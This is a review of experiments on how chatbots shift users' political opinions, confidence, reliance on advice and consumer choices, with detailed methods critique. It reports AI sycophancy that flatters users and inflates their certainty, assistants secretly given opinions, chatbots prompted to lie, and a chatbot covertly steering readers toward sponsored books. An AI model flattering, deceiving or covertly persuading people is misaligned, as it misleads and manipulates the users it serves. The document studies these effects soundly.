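Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, set the expected direction of influence differently. They asked 43 models to answer policy questions as an American voter would, with one word such as "support" or "oppose". For each of four topics, they picked the models with the most conservative and most liberal answers. If a model's opinions influence its users, their views should move towards its answers.

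In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, they were randomly assigned to talk with a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning model or a model instructed to present both sides, or to have no conversation. The leaning models were told either to argue their side or only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Conversations lasted three minutes, and participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

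A model told to argue its side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than a model left to behave naturally. Without that instruction, the effect was −0.2 points (p = 0.83). The paper gives the interval around that estimate as odds ratios, which convert to roughly −1.7 to 1.4 percentage points at the same rate as the paper's other estimates.

The paper's abstract also reports that talking to a model shifted voters by 3.5 percentage points on average. This average includes both chatbots that argued and chatbots that did not, so it would have been higher if the researchers had assigned more people to the first kind. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of ordinary use.

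| | Shu and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read two summaries | Chat for three minutes about a proposal |
| Subject | Two little-known historical events | Gun control, immigration, police, taxes |
| Baseline | Wikipedia | Balanced chatbot or no conversation |
| Outcome | Opinions on related issues, from 1 to 5 | Support for or opposition to the proposal |
| Uninstructed effect | 0.10 in the liberal direction | −0.2 percentage points towards the model's side |
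| Instructed effect | 0.21 (liberal framing), 0.11 (conservative framing) | 10.6 percentage points more than uninstructed |

Any of the first four rows could explain the different results. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few have one on a 1919 strike. Someone who reads a summary gets only what the model included, while someone who chats can steer towards what they want to know. A five-point scale also registers small shifts that wouldn't turn an opponent of a proposal into a supporter.

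Another possibility is that the unsteered chatbots had little slant to pass on. A model that picks "oppose" when it has to answer in one word may still give both sides in a conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues replayed political questions from real ChatGPT users to five newer models. Other language models rated between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral, although these judges often disagreed. In the experiment itself, 50% of the unsteered conversations ended on the model's side, compared with 60% of the steered ones, but that figure doesn't measure how far the unsteered chatbots' arguments leaned. The null result is therefore good evidence about short chats with these models as they normally behave, but weaker evidence that slanted information has no effect.

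The two results are also statistically closer than they look. Using a common conversion from odds ratios to standard deviations, the second experiment rules out effects above roughly 0.1 standard deviations for either the conservative-leaning or the liberal-leaning models. The history experiment's estimate is 0.14, but its interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, so a true effect of 0.05 would fit both results. Researchers could test default summaries of gun policy, or unsteered chats about the Seattle strike, to find out whether the subject or the format matters more.

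### Deliberative polls as a standard

Even a clear effect wouldn't show whether the influence was bad. A user who learns how a carbon tax works and changes their mind has been influenced, and few people would object. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compared the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers shows roughly how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider the issues.

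The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals with a model that acted as a discussion partner rather than an advocate. The rest, an active control group, talked about travel.

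For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but it was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and an association was harder to detect. A direct test of whether the association differs between the groups would be more convincing than finding a significant result in only one of them.

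These chats changed people's views, unlike the unsteered ones in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment. They lasted about ten minutes instead of three, and a 0–10 scale picks up smaller changes than a yes/no answer. The two experiments also looked for different kinds of change. Aldahoul and colleagues tested for movement towards the model's measured ideology, and that test could miss an effect such as people becoming warmer towards nuclear power because they learned something about it.

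The average participant's ratings changed by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These numbers overstate the influence because they count changes in either direction, and people who rate something twice seldom give exactly the same answer, even when nothing has influenced them.

The benchmark can show that chatbots move people in roughly the same direction as a process that many consider fair, but not that they do so for the same reasons. The changes will also match if the experts who prepare the briefing materials share a slant with the texts that train the models. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no briefing is free of bias, that the polls go out of date, and that a model could sometimes be marked down for informing people better than a poll did.

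Even when the chats and the original polls moved average opinion in the same direction, they could differ in how they affected the spread of opinions. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the chats (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they did not test this.

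### Assistants that agree with the user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) introduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the merits, with an example about film length. A chatbot will probably say the user has a point if asked whether films are getting longer, and probably say the same if asked whether they are getting shorter.

Sycophancy pushes different people in different directions, so its effect may not show up in the average opinion. Suppose half the participants rate their support for gun control at 70 out of 100 and half rate it at 30. After they talk to a chatbot that agrees with everyone, the first half is at 75 and the second at 25. The average is still 50, although everyone has moved. Researchers therefore measure how far people move from the midpoint, or how much surer they become of their original view.

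*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. As Tech Policy Press describes in *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how strongly they supported, for example, gun control, and how certain they were. They were then randomly assigned to talk to one kind of chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with the user had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic ones. The paper was still a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

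Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics in *Science*. They first tested the default behaviour of 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models took the poster's side in 51% of one set of cases. The set included a case where someone left rubbish in a park without bins.

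They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In some, participants read about a conflict and an AI's response to it. In others, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. A single interaction with a sycophantic model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. The Decoder puts the drop in willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict at up to 28%, the largest of several estimates. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

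In the reading experiments, the comparison group read responses from a model instructed to be critical of the user. The difference between the groups could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them apologetic, or both. A third group with an ordinary assistant, or with no advice, would help separate these effects. Since the default models affirmed users so often, an ordinary assistant might have had an effect closer to the sycophantic model's, but that is a guess until it is tested.

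The earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic responses were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Users may have become less willing to apologise simply because the responses didn't remind them how the other person felt.

A chatbot prompted to disagree with someone may not keep disagreeing. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a static statement against their view, and the other two debated a chatbot that started out opposed to them. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs during the debate, and it moved further when the chatbot had personal information about them. With about 90 people per group, the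 study could easily have missed a modest change in opinion. The chatbot's drift is another reason to check the transcripts. Longer experiments would be needed to detect effects that build up over weeks of such accommodation.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

People who write with an AI assistant may adopt its opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Posts written with the assistant tended to favor its side, and so did the writers' answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

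Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

Both papers are about stealth persuasion, since the researchers gave the assistant an opinion without telling users. They show what a company could do with a writing tool, but can't show how much an ordinary one influences people. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people who use an unmodified assistant with people who write alone.

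In the follow-up's second baseline, participants saw similar suggestions as static text and wrote without the assistant. Their attitudes moved less than those of participants who used it, so exposure to the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect. People may come to agree with a sentence because they have put it in their own post, or they may read suggestions more carefully when they have to accept or reject them.

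### Changing the style but not the information

Agreement, tone and detail usually change together, so an experiment on one of them has to hold the others constant. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tried to do this for detail and confidence. They showed 304 Americans factual claims and opinions. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100, read an AI's response to it, and then rated the statement again. A response had either one fact and one source, or at least two of each plus statistics. Its tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or very confident ("undoubtedly"). Each participant saw all six combinations of detail and confidence.

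Among hedged responses, detailed ones moved beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Among brief responses, neutral ones moved beliefs an estimated 5.8 points further than hedged ones, and very confident ones 3.4 points further than hedged ones. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of detail depended on tone.

The detailed responses contained more evidence, so the effect of detail isn't an effect of style. The comparison of tone isolates style better, because a language model rewrote the same response with either hedges or confident phrases. But a hedge also gives readers information, and a sensible reader with no other source should change their beliefs less when an assistant says it can't give a definitive answer. The experiment can't separate this from a mere reaction to tone.

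Participants also misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from the AI's actual position 19.3% of the time, but away from the position they thought it held only 12.2% of the time. Asking participants which side they thought the AI was on, as Wu and colleagues did, takes one question and keeps researchers from mistaking a misreading for resistance.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, controlled the information more closely. They invented a city that faces flooding and a group of experts who recommend setting aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. The 407 British participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. The participants then talked to an assistant that gave everyone the same pre-written arguments against the experts.

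The researchers varied two of the assistant's traits in a 2×2 factorial design. A warm assistant praised the question and used emojis, while a neutral one did neither. A contextualised assistant explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, while the other explained them plainly. The assistant was instructed to argue a case, but the same method would work for an assistant that only informs.

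The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth reduced this effect by 7.2 points, and adding only contextualisation reduced it by 7.1. With both added, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than the plain assistant's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Warmth's main effect, an average loss of only 1.5 points, is misleading because it combines two opposite effects. By the paper's estimates, warmth weakened the effect of plain explanations by 7.2 points and strengthened that of contextualised ones by 4.1.

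The pattern needs replication, because the p-values for the two traits and their interaction lie between 0.017 and 0.033. Decisions didn't match the pattern in confidence. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between styles. There was no control group that decided twice without talking to the assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

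Even with fixed arguments, contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and both traits made answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the interaction remained, but warmth and contextualisation no longer had significant effects on their own. This doesn't show that length or readability was the real cause, because the styles had changed both. Researchers can avoid the problem by matching length before the experiment, for example by adding neutral text to the plain version.

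For written answers, the safest method is to decide on the claims first, have a model rewrite them in each style, and then ask someone who doesn't know the study's purpose to check that no claim has been added, dropped or made more certain. Live conversations are harder to match, because people may ask a friendly assistant different questions and so get different facts. Yazan and colleagues reduced this problem by giving participants questions to ask and the assistant a template for its answers, but this also made the conversation less like ordinary use.

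Sycophancy includes the choice of facts, so holding the facts constant would remove some of what researchers want to study. They can instead vary praise and facts separately, giving some people praise with balanced facts and others one-sided facts without praise. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. The *Science* experiments fit this, since The Decoder reports that giving the sycophantic model a neutral tone did not change its effect. If this holds up, making assistants less gushing would make them less pleasant to use without reducing their influence much.

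## Measuring beliefs, reliance and decisions

Beliefs, attitudes and decisions can change separately, so an experiment's findings depend on which of them the researchers measure. Questionnaire ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Choices that require participants to give up money, effort or privacy are harder to arrange, but they more closely resemble the decisions that people worry about.

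### What ratings miss

Most of these experiments use a slider from 0 to 100. A slider can pick up small changes and needs little explanation, but the same number can mean different things.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before three elections. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates: Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States in 2024, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada in 2025, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland in 2025. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference on a slider with one candidate at 0 and the other at 100. Two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, point out in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that a 50 on this scale could mean liking both candidates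 equally, disliking both equally, or not caring. If Harris is at 0 and Trump at 100, someone who moves from 80 to 70 may have come to like Harris more or Trump less. A separate slider for each candidate would show which.

People who start at one end of a scale also can't move any further in that direction. Participants rated how likely they were to vote, and at least half of the Trump supporters started at 100%. Among those who started lower, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the rating by 4.0 points compared with the pro-Harris one, while the difference was 0.8 points among those already at 100%. The overall average of 2.2 points therefore understates the effect on people whose rating could still rise.

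Averaging several questions on the same subject reduces the noise in any one answer. If the answers to any two questions correlate at 0.5, the average of four has a reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise, of

(4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8,

compared with 0.5 for a single question. But an average can hide what changed. If a chatbot convinces people that the tram is cheap but not that it is useful, a combined score shows only a modest rise in support. A statement that a model writes for each participant, as in the conspiracy experiments, fits that person's belief better than a standard question, but participants then rate different claims.

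Some studies ask people to rate the message instead of the issue. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. Such ratings are weak evidence of persuasion. As *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) points out, people can think better of a message without changing their attitude to its subject.

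### Why researchers ask before and after

Voters differ widely in how much they like Trump, and a ten-minute conversation accounts for very little of that variation. If researchers ask for ratings only after the conversation, the existing differences between voters make the estimated treatment effect less precise. Asking beforehand as well lets researchers adjust for most of these differences. If the two ratings correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the standard error of the treatment effect by about √(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it by 40%.

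The gain in precision from using an earlier rating was much larger for American voters' views of Trump and Harris, because those views were so stable. Lin and colleagues' main model, which relied mostly on the earlier rating, explained 94% of the variation in the later one. The difference between the two chatbots was 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.7. Without the earlier rating, the interval would have run from about −0.6 to 6.3, and the researchers could not have ruled out that the chatbots had no effect. They would have needed about 37,000 participants instead of 2,306 to get the same precision.

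Answering a question once can also change how people answer it the second time. Someone who has just answered 80 may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the treatment look weaker. Others may take the repeated question as a hint that their answer should change. A control group that also answers twice corrects for these effects, unless being asked first makes people more stubborn only when a chatbot argues with them.

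Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the first question a few days earlier or by placing it among many others. They can measure it by leaving the question out for a random part of the sample and checking whether the treatment effect differs there. The estimate for that part is noisier, so the check needs many people.

### Why 4 points are not 4 per cent of votes

In the best-known result from the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports. These are points on a slider that measures how strongly people prefer a candidate. They are not a percentage of votes, because a vote changes only when someone's preference switches from one candidate to the other.

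Suppose 1,000 voters have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each moves 4 points towards Harris. The 40 voters between 50 and 54 cross the midpoint, so 4% of votes change. If all 1,000 had started at 90, no votes would change. If 40 voters had instead moved from 100 to 0 while the rest stayed put, 4% of votes would change. The average shift is 4 points in all three cases, so the average alone doesn't show how many votes changed or how far each voter moved. The 3.9-point shift also applies only to Trump supporters, who made up 45% of the sample.

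Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. The Canadian and Polish effects are for the standard prompt.

| Outcome | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, all prompts | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidate preference, in points | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
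| Would vote for the candidate, in percentage points | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Likelihood of voting among the candidate's supporters, in points | Harris 2.1, Trump 2.2 | Carney 0.5, Poilievre 1.6 (neither significant) | Trzaskowski 4.4, Nawrocki −2.0 (not significant) |

The preference and vote effects are often close, but in Poland they differed in the first round of the election, which is the round shown in the table. When participants had to choose between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki in a possible runoff, the effects on their votes rose to 11.4 and 13.3 percentage points. The same conversations thus had twice as large an effect on Nawrocki's vote in the runoff as in the first round. This is probably because voters had other candidates to choose from in the first round, while the slider, like the runoff, offered only two.

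The size of the measured effect also depends on the comparison used. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched (The Star, *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). That is close to the difference in support between participants who talked to the two opposing chatbots. Compared with participants' own earlier answers, support rose by only 5.0 percentage points for Carney after the pro-Carney conversations, and by 7.2 for Poilievre after the standard pro-Poilievre ones. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's support by 2.1 percentage points, measured the same way.

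A yes/no question is closer to the decision than a slider, but it can miss smaller effects. In the Canadian experiment, forbidding the chatbot to use facts cut its effect on candidate preference from 10.0 points to 4.2 (p < 0.001). The effect on votes for Carney also roughly halved, from 8.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but this change could have been chance (p = 0.079), so a researcher who had asked only about votes might have concluded that facts didn't matter.

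### Measuring how long an effect lasts

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. In the tram example, the immediate effect was 7 points, and the treated group had risen from 50 to 58. Suppose that a month later the treated group is at 54 and the control group is at 52. The effect is now 2 points, so its durability is 2/7, or 29%. Looking only at the treated group would suggest 50%, because it has kept 4 of its 8 points. But some of those 4 points would have come anyway, because the control group has also become fonder of the tram.

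In the American election experiment, about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days, according to a referee in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. If that share applies to the 2.9-point difference between the chatbots, about 1 point remained. The 34% share is close to the one-month figure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and much lower than the share in the conspiracy experiments.

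Durability, the share of the immediate effect that remains later, is hard to estimate precisely when effects are small. If the immediate effect is between 2 and 4 points and the later one is between 0 and 2, durability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Reporting both effects in points, with their intervals, is more informative than reporting a percentage alone. Low durability could mean that people forgot the conversation or that the other side's campaign won them back.

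### Answers that please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they have guessed what a study is about. They can guess easily when a survey asks about a candidate, provides a chatbot that praises the candidate and then repeats the question. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The effect could bias results in either direction, since some people like to help a researcher and others like to show that they can't be swayed.

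One check is to ask about neighbouring topics, as Lin and colleagues did in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among 193 voters without strong views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those whose chatbot argued against it. The difference was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 on legalising drugs and 5.3 on synthetic drugs. There was no clear difference on cannabis (2.6 points), and none at all on whether states or the federal government should decide.

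This pattern shows that people didn't simply rate everything higher after a friendly chat. It fits a real change of mind, which would presumably spread to related questions and have less effect on more distant ones. But a participant who wanted to please could have produced a similar pattern by working out which answers the chatbot's arguments supported.

Researchers can also make the purpose harder to guess by putting the tram question in a later survey about city life that seems unrelated to the chatbot. A delay helps too, though people may still recognise the question. If the effect is smaller after a month, either the persuasion or the wish to please may have worn off. Another check is to tell some participants the purpose and compare their results with those of the others. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell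 about as much as usual, or slightly less. This is some evidence that people weren't just trying to please the researchers, although the warning may have made some participants resist.

Researchers can also use money to discourage false answers. If a question has a correct answer, they can pay participants for accuracy, so that anyone who answers just to please them gives up money. An opinion of a tram has no correct answer to reward, but researchers can let participants act on that opinion at their own expense.

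### Reliance when there is a right answer

When questions have correct answers, researchers can measure both how much people rely on an assistant and whether they rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. Suppose half of an assistant's advice is wrong. One person accepts 60% of the advice whether it is right or wrong, and another accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Both accept 60% overall, but only the second person's reliance is calibrated.

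Jones and colleagues studied this with the question-and-answer task described earlier. In the first four of the five conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the correct answer, a mixed advisor did so twice, and an unhelpful advisor never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from −100 to 100, with one answer at each end. Someone who went from 80% confident in A to 60% confident in B had therefore moved 140 points, which the researchers halved to 70 to match other studies.

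They also varied feedback. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and could see how often the advisor had been right. Others never found out, which is probably closer to how people use assistants for advice about history, relationships or politics.

In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the final conversation.

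| Advisor's record | Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | Sure and right, with feedback (Experiment 3) | Sure and right, no feedback (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95 | 90 | 67 | 38 |
| Mixed | 80 | 88 | – | – |
| Unhelpful | 61 | 89 | 21 | 48 |

People followed the helpful advisor much more than the unhelpful one when they received feedback, but the advisor's helpfulness made no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the unhelpful advisor more often (48% versus 38%), but this could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Experiments 1 and 2 ran at different times, so their results might have differed because their participants did. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the effect of feedback appeared again (p < 0.001).

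These percentages include people who would have switched anyway. The researchers assumed that someone with no confidence in their answer would switch half the time and someone who was certain would never switch. On that assumption, about 40% would have switched by chance in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 3. The advice then accounts for only about 21 points of the unhelpful advisor's 61%, but about 45 points of the 48% in Experiment 3. The researchers could have tested the assumption with a control group that answered twice without advice.

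The comparison between advisors shows whether people adjust to a track record, which is only part of calibrated reliance. In Experiment 3, the helpful advisor was right four times and then wrong, and the 67% who followed its wrong advice had good reason to trust it. Comparing true and false advice in conversations where the advisor's record didn't indicate which was which tests whether people can recognise bad advice on a particular question. Across all four experiments, AI advisors persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 for those who had been 90% confident. People were thus worst at spotting bad advice when they were unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask for advice.

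Even this gap may not be entirely due to people's judgment, because the chatbot sometimes abandoned the falsehood it was assigned and agreed with participants, which made it unlikely to persuade them. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to argue for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it argued for the truth. On a question about a sourdough starter, it abandoned the false answer 54% of the time.

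Asking people how much they trust an assistant would have given different results from measuring whether they followed its advice. In Experiment 2, participants said the helpful advisor had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a 1-to-7 scale), but they followed both equally. Some of them seem to have noticed the difference without acting on it.

The unhelpful advisor was more extreme than an ordinary assistant that makes mistakes, because its prompt required it to persuade and allowed it to lie. Participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and conversations in Experiment 1 averaged only 1.2 minutes. The study is good evidence that people need feedback to learn which chatbots to trust, but the percentages would probably differ in everyday use.

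### Choices with something at stake

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, signing also meant agreeing to receive email updates from the organisation. This is a minor inconvenience, but few people would accept it just to please a researcher. The first experiment also measured effort by letting participants click up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks, or about 7 pence (p = 0.015), but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The conversation also made people 11.3 percentage points less likely to redirect the money they had raised to another charity. These results, together with a small increase in donations, suggest that people were more willing to sign a petition or direct money than to do tedious work.

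In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. These were no better on average than the others, so without promotion people should have picked one about 20% of the time. With that baseline, the researchers could measure influence without knowing anyone's taste in books.

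| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The paper's main comparison is 61.2% against 22.4%, but those two groups differed in both interface and persuasion. Persuasion alone added 34.4 percentage points, based on comparing the persuasive chatbot with the one that only showed sponsored books first. The chatbots often described the other books briefly or with caveats, and conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice.

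The labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the interval ranges from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so labels could still have a useful effect. The labelled and secretive chatbots ran about two weeks after the other three, which makes comparisons between the two batches slightly less reliable.

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that really were. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. With the ordinary persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, and those who did were right about 80% of the time. The score is low mostly because people didn't suspect anything. A demand effect is also unlikely, because people can't go along with a purpose they haven't noticed.

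Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking one dollar. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so the result may only show that people cared little about their book, regardless of how they had come to choose it.

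After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group. Some people probably felt cheated. But participants made this second choice just after being told the study was about manipulation, so it may itself reflect a demand effect.

### Whether changed minds lead to action

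In the petition experiments, the chatbots that changed people's opinions more did not get more people to sign. In the first experiment, chatbots prompted to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. They raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for other prompts. In the second, the strongest of the eight strategies had more than ten times the effect of the weakest on support, but only about one and a half times the effect on signing.

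The American election experiment had a similar result. The chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, and raised the likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they argued for. A candidate's supporters had little room on the scale to rate that candidate higher, which may explain part of the split. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this in the petition data and found that it didn't explain the split there.

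These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the people who became more supportive were the ones who signed. Even if they were, the change in attitude might not have caused the signature, because some people may respond more to any request. In the book experiment, people's choices changed greatly, yet those who had used a chatbot were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

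The choice of outcome can also affect how AI compares with people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. An experiment that measured only intentions could have found people more persuasive, even if both would have led to the same behaviour.

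## Recruiting participants and excluding invalid responses

A treatment effect is an average over the people who took part, so it depends on who signed up, whom the researchers turned away and who left before the end. Researchers now also have to check whether the answers came from a person.

### Whom each source reaches

Many of these experiments recruit through online platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch, where people sign up to take surveys for money. Prolific had about 200,000 active users in late 2024, according to Zulkey (2024). These platforms can supply thousands of participants quickly, but only people who are comfortable with computers and willing to do odd tasks for small sums. They probably have few users who avoid chatbots. People in a mental health crisis, whom many worry about most, are unlikely to take surveys.

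The two experiments by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy beliefs show some of the gaps in who takes part. Everyone took part in English. The average age in Study 1 was 36, with a standard deviation of 11 years, so few participants can have been over 65. Study 2 excluded anyone whose only device was a phone, because the chat didn't display reliably on mobile browsers. The researchers turned away 483 of 2,082 entrants for using a phone or tablet.

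Universities have pools of students who take part in experiments for course credit or a small payment. Jones and colleagues used psychology students from such pools in most of their experiments. Researchers can watch these students in a laboratory, but the students are mostly young and all in higher education.

In a quota sample, researchers set targets for certain traits and recruit until the sample meets those targets. Study 2 balanced the parties this way (47% Democrats and 47% Republicans), while only 23% of participants in Study 1 were Republicans. A quota controls only the traits it covers, so balancing the parties doesn't bring in people who never take online surveys.

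For a probability sample, researchers invite people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all postal addresses, so they can reach people who would never have joined a platform. This costs far more, though, and many people decline, perhaps especially when the invitation is to chat with an AI.

### When an unrepresentative sample biases the effect

Suppose regular chatbot users rate the tram line at 60 on average and people who avoid chatbots rate it at 40. If the tram chatbot raises both groups' ratings by 7 points, any mix of the two groups gives an effect of 7. A sample with too many regular users would overstate how popular the tram is but still give the correct effect.

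Now suppose the chatbot raises regular users by 8 points and avoiders by 4, and that each group makes up half the population. The true average effect is 6. A sample with 90% regular users gives

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 points.

The estimate is biased only when the effect varies with a trait on which the sample differs from the population.

Trust in AI seems to be such a trait, since the effect in the conspiracy experiments grew by about 2.1 points with each point of trust on a seven-point scale. Participants' average trust was 4.2 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2. If the public's average trust were one point lower, the effect on the public would be about 2 points smaller, assuming that sceptics who join survey platforms react like those who don't.

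Researchers can correct for a known imbalance by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, and it can't help with a group with no members in the sample. For example, weighting a CloudResearch sample won't show how a chatbot affects someone in the middle of a manic episode.

### From 3,988 entrants to 1,290

Exclusions change the population further. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues dropped about two thirds of the people who entered.

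| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| (Entered the survey) | – | 3,988 |
| Failed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs | 8 | 3,980 |
| Used a mobile device | 20 | 3,960 |
| Failed or didn't reach the attention check | 297 | 3,663 |
| Didn't reach the AI conversation | 163 | 3,500 |
| Had been assigned to a pilot arm with another model | 173 | 3,327 |
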